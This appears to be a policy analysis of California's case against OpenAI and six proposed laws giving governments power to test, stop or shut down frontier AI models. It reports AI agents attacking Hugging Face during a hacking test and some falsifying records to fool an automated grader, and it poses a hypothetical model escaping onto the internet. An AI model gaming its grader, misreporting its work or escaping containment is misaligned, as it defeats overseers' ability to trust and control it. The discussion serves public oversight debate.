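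Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the doctrine to a maker of opioid painkillers. California's emphasis on what OpenAI knew follows the pattern of the paint case.

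### Why the state used general law

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but its reporting rules don't cover the attack well. The act requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Developers must report other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk, and no published account puts the attack's damage close to the act's threshold for one.

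A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack might qualify, because the test was designed to measure hacking and some agents tried to falsify records of their work. OpenAI could reply that those agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, and that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased. The state would have to win that argument before it could penalize OpenAI for failing to report.

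SB 53 also offers the state weaker remedies. Outside its whistleblower provisions, the act provides for penalties but not for court orders to change unsafe practices. Under the nuisance claim, by contrast, a court could order OpenAI to isolate its tests in a specific way. Legislators left this route open by stating that the act doesn't limit remedies under other laws. A breach of SB 53 could in principle also support the unfair-competition claim, because unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices.

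The most important difference is the standard of behavior. According to Mint, Bonta sums up the law as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place". SB 53 contains no such rule. Its introductory findings say that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but its enforceable sections don't require due care. Under the general laws, the state can accuse OpenAI of carelessness regardless of what its framework promised, so those laws could apply to Company C as well as Company B.

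That breadth makes the general laws unpredictable. A developer can't look up what "proper safeguards" are, and a court will decide only after the fact, possibly years later. The first of the lead-paint plaintiffs sued in 2000 and the settlement came in 2019, while frontier models change within months.

A court order would also bind only OpenAI, like the safety floor for one team that could raise the danger in the two-team race. Whether an order would have that effect here depends partly on how much money and time it takes to isolate tests properly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If so, a rule for every frontier developer would be safer than an order against one, although a ruling against OpenAI would also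 be a warning to its rivals.

OpenAI asked for such a rule in August, three months before the lawsuit, though it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might also be necessary. His worry has limited force while the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become serious if legislators lowered that threshold.

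### Other investigations

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a demand can lead to more lawsuits under each state's consumer law, though it imposes no penalty by itself.

An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission's main tool, a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, resembles California's first claim. The ban works well against a company that lies about its safety measures but less well against one that admits they are weak.

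### Trusting without much verifying

The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies and empowers governments to verify. The act provides much more trust than verification. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews companies' incident reports and receives summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. The act does not authorize the office's staff to enter a company, test a model or read the records behind a summary. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year supports this prediction, since a watchdog group made the first accusation and Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did.

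Ziosi and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, and think California's early choices will shape how the state manages these risks for years. It has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to prioritize. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the level of detail matters. Vague frameworks would leave the state little to enforce, but companies required to be specific may promise only what they already do.

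They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Another worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with little human involvement. SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a model to outsiders, but a company could use an unreleased model for months to build its successor. The company itself writes the framework and quarterly summaries that are supposed to cover this internal use.

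Few people have the expertise that developers, government and researchers all need. By the time Carnegie published the report, one of its writers worked at Anthropic, another worked at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. This doesn't mean the report is biased, and the office needs people who know the subject. But some of the people best able to check developers will have worked for them or may hope to.

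### What one year can show

A single year of data on catastrophes would show almost no effect from even a very effective law. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without the law, and the law either halves that risk or does nothing. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 99% if the law halves the risk and 98% if it does nothing, so one such year is very weak evidence that the law works. It would take about 295 such years in a row before the record was 20 times as likely if the law halves the risk as if it does nothing.

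Smaller incidents are more common, but the first year's count would be hard to interpret. Developers began to disclose more after July, and their models became better at hacking over the same months. Any change in developers' behavior could also come from the attack itself, the threat of lawsuits or the White House accord. There is no comparison group either, because every leading US developer does business in California.

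Much of the evidence is also secret. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries starting in January 2027, but these will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. If the first summary includes few incidents, that could mean developers had a safe year, or that hardly anything short of a death meets the law's definition of an incident. Most of the 80 incidents in California's complaint might never appear in the summary.

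## Bills that would give governments power over development

None of the state laws on frontier AI lets an official stop a model before it does harm. By early December 2026, members of Congress and California's governor had put forward six main proposals that would allow this, but none had become law. The proposals differ in who would test a model, who could stop it, how early in development that power would apply, and when the power would take effect.

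### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills with a similar design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked the Senate in September for examinations at both points. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

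The draft is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models by agreement, make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

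Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test the models. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside the companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one in July. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a wider group of developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. Licensed evaluators would also assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These evaluators would have a reason to be strict that Gujarat's pollution auditors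 lacked, because they could lose their licenses if a model they had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The exception is if the evaluator had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make.

Under the July text, a model is safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can easily meet this standard with optimistic forecasts. If a model's expected harm were $100 billion, its developer would pass by persuading an evaluator to expect $200 billion in benefits.

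The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's but adds help with a "cyber weapon". It could therefore cover the attack by the man with a grudge, which California's definition seems to miss, as long as the help he got wasn't publicly available.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

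### A kill switch, a ban and California's plan

The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that such incidents include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If a company's managers value a week's lead at $20 million, the penalty for one day could equal what they would gain.

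The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw "superintelligence" and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards were in place. Accounts differ on what the permanent ban covers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), published before the bill was introduced, describes a ban on developing and deploying such systems, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a ban on releasing them.

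California's plan comes from recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on November 18. Random Lengths News reports that the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the plan in more detail. The state would license the evaluators, give them full access to people and information, and see their unredacted findings. Companies would have to prove they were following the rules, and a court could require that proof before allowing any further development. Companies would also report each quarter how much of their computing power went to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share.

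The table compares the six proposals. The FRONTIER row uses the July text for dates, because the revision may change them.

| Proposal | Who does the testing | Who could stop a model | Earliest stage covered | When the power would begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Development, through limits on pace | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
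| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The new regulator, by refusing approval | Before release | Once the regulator has set up its evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organizations | Commerce Secretary | Development | Main rules within 180 days; audits within a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No outside testing in the sponsors' summary | Department of Homeland Security | After a system is on offer to others | Rules within 90 days |
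| California's plan | Evaluators licensed by the state | The state | Training | January 2028 by default |
| Superintelligence ban | A new federal department would police the industry | Congress, through the ban itself | Development | A pause comes first, until federal safeguards exist |

### A dangerous test of an unreleased model

Suppose a company is testing how well an unreleased model can break into power grids. On Monday, the staff discover that the model has reached the internet. It hasn't harmed anyone yet. A rival is about to release its own model, so the managers decide to let the test run until Friday.

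The Kill Switch Act might miss this case. As Broadband Breakfast quotes the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The operator must also offer the system to others, and the system must have earned at least $500 million the year before, but a model that nobody outside the company can use has earned nothing. The company would also have 15 days to report an incident, while the test ends in four days.

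If the model attacked a real grid on Wednesday, the government could argue that the incident had moved outside the test. That argument might overcome the exclusion for testing, but it would not satisfy the requirement that the system be offered to others. The attack on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty, because it began in a test and most of the agents ran on an internal model. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack.

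Some exclusion makes sense because testers try to make models misbehave, and a company that had to report every success would overwhelm the government with reports. The FRONTIER Act's July text has a narrower exclusion. It leaves out deception during an evaluation designed to provoke deception, but counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even during a test. The text doesn't define "loss of control", so the managers might claim they still had control because they could switch the model off.

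Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording covers the test, but the Secretary would have to hear about it before Friday and find a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A model built to attack grids and connected to the internet could plausibly meet that standard, but an agent searching for the answers to an exercise, as in July, might not.

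Evaluators under the SAFE draft would have the best chance of hearing about an escape in time, because they would already be on site. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which seems to cover this case. It is unclear whether a hacking test counts as internal deployment. If it doesn't, the model could escape before the evaluators were due to examine it.

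A license that a company needs only for release would come too late to block a reckless test. The MONITOR Act could still deter managers from running such a test if they expected the regulator to refuse approval afterward, but a manager who hoped to keep an AI's escape secret would have less to fear.

California's plan fits the case well. The company would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Most reports would be due within two days, which here means by Wednesday. The state could then order a shutdown, because the danger was imminent and the company wasn't acting. The report would still depend on the managers' honesty unless an evaluator saw the alert.

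Under the Casar and Sanders bill, the company might not have the model, because the temporary pause could have stopped its development. After the pause, the outcome would depend on whether the model counted as superintelligent.

### What Anthropic has proposed

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

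In the test case, an independent evaluator who noticed the danger on Monday would have 72 hours to tell the department, so the warning might not arrive until Thursday. The department would then have one day to prepare and win a case.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

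Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Evidence from Gujarat supports him. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. Anthropic later said it would revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

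The outline that Dario Amodei published on November 30 is much stronger. Common Dreams (2026) reports that it includes embedded evaluators, independent testing, and risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and that it would let the government block unsafe models. It also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the test case, an evaluator could find the open connection early, and the managers would have less reason to hurry if their rival faced the same wait.

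Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, objects that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A simplified example supports his point. Suppose a company now takes six months to develop each generation of models, and AI cuts that to one month. A 90-day wait would raise the total to four months, which is still faster than today. A longer wait, or one that grew as development sped up, would slow progress more.

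Bullock agrees with much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it, because the leaked draft is the only federal bill he knows of that the company has promoted. Amodei says that passing such legislation will be one of his top priorities, and the company can show that he means it by publicly supporting a bill that would let the government stop Anthropic's models.

### Too few evaluators

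Several of these proposals depend on people who can examine a frontier model, and there aren't yet enough of them. Wiblin, who supports California's plan, acknowledges this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposal for testing before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

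By a rough estimate, the staff shortage seems manageable for testing before release. If five developers each released four major models a year, and one team needed six weeks to examine each model, the work would take that team 120 weeks. Three teams could finish it within the year if the releases were evenly spaced, though they rarely would be. Continuous oversight of training would take far more people. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be set up faster than a private industry of evaluators and be more independent. The government would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

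Hiring wouldn't overcome the limits of the tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement. This is a strong argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against containment rules, because an inspector can check compliance without predicting what the model will do.

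### Laws that arrive late

Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the biggest problem with the SAFE draft. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect in September 2028. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027. Even if this forecast is years too early, the models evaluators examined in late 2028 would be very different from those legislators had in mind.

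The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders long before then, but they would be of limited use without evaluators or incident reports to reveal an emergency. Congress could impose simple duties first, such as reporting escapes and isolating hacking tests, and leave the licensing of evaluators until later.

California has two ways to bring a law into effect before January 2028. An urgency law takes effect on the day the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has welcomed standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He did not mention the cap on computing power for AI-run research, which Wiblin considers the most important part.

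Bills in Congress face a bigger obstacle, a possible veto by President Trump, who has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Starting in January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before January 3, when it would otherwise expire.

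### Definitions that companies can work around

A cap on the share of computing power that goes to AI-run research would still let the total amount grow as a company adds chips. Suppose a company uses 80,000 of its 200,000 chips, or 40%, for such research, and the state caps the share at 10%. If the company grows to a million chips, it can legally use 100,000, more than before the cap. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, though better algorithms would still allow more research per chip. Wiblin also warns that companies could relabel the work unless the law defines AI research carefully.

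The FRONTIER Act's July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The new regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, so covering dangerous models trained with less computing power would require a new law. Letting the regulator lower the threshold too would fix this but would also give officials more discretion.

A more basic problem with the proposed ban on superintelligence is how it defines the term. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include being able to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Some existing models have broken into secured systems, so the ban might cover them if meeting one criterion is enough. If a model has to meet every criterion, a developer could avoid the ban by making sure that people could always switch the model off. That would improve safety, but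 it would allow much of what Casar and Sanders want to prohibit.

### Challenges in court

Wiblin expects companies to argue that California's plan violates free speech, tries to regulate other states and denies due process.

The free-speech claim is strongest when the state tells a company what to publish. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule about isolating a test machine doesn't force anyone to express an opinion, and a required report on how many chips a company uses for research is mostly factual, so both should be easier to defend.

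In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. But that law applied to meat sold in California. A cap on research at a data center in Texas would be harder to justify on that basis, especially if the company used the resulting model only internally.

Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately, partly because owners could get a prompt hearing. A law allowing AI shutdowns would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it required evidence of danger and gave the company a quick appeal.

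### Foreign rivals and political misuse

Stopping one test delays a developer by days or weeks, which gives foreign developers little time to catch up. A permanent ban or a tight cap on AI-run research could delay developers by years, so the fear of falling behind foreign developers deserves much more weight in those cases. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. To answer him, Casar and Sanders would need other countries to accept similar limits, or a way to deny those countries advanced chips. California's rules could apply to foreign companies that do business in the state, but its inspectors couldn't easily enter a laboratory in Beijing.

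Officials could also use a stop order to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because the federal government placed export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and lifted them only around the start of July, after a standoff described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The leaked draft's requirement to go to court first would protect developers from a vindictive official, but would let the dangerous test run until Friday.

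A compromise would let an order take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge could weigh the harm from stopping the model against the harm from letting it run. A wrongly accused company would lose two weeks, about as long as OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training in August.

Officials could also misuse the power by protecting a favored company from it. Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market, so his Commerce Secretary might hesitate to stop a leading developer even when the evidence was strong. The main federal bills now leave room for stronger state laws, which would let California act if the federal government refused. But developers would then have to worry about mistakes by both governments.
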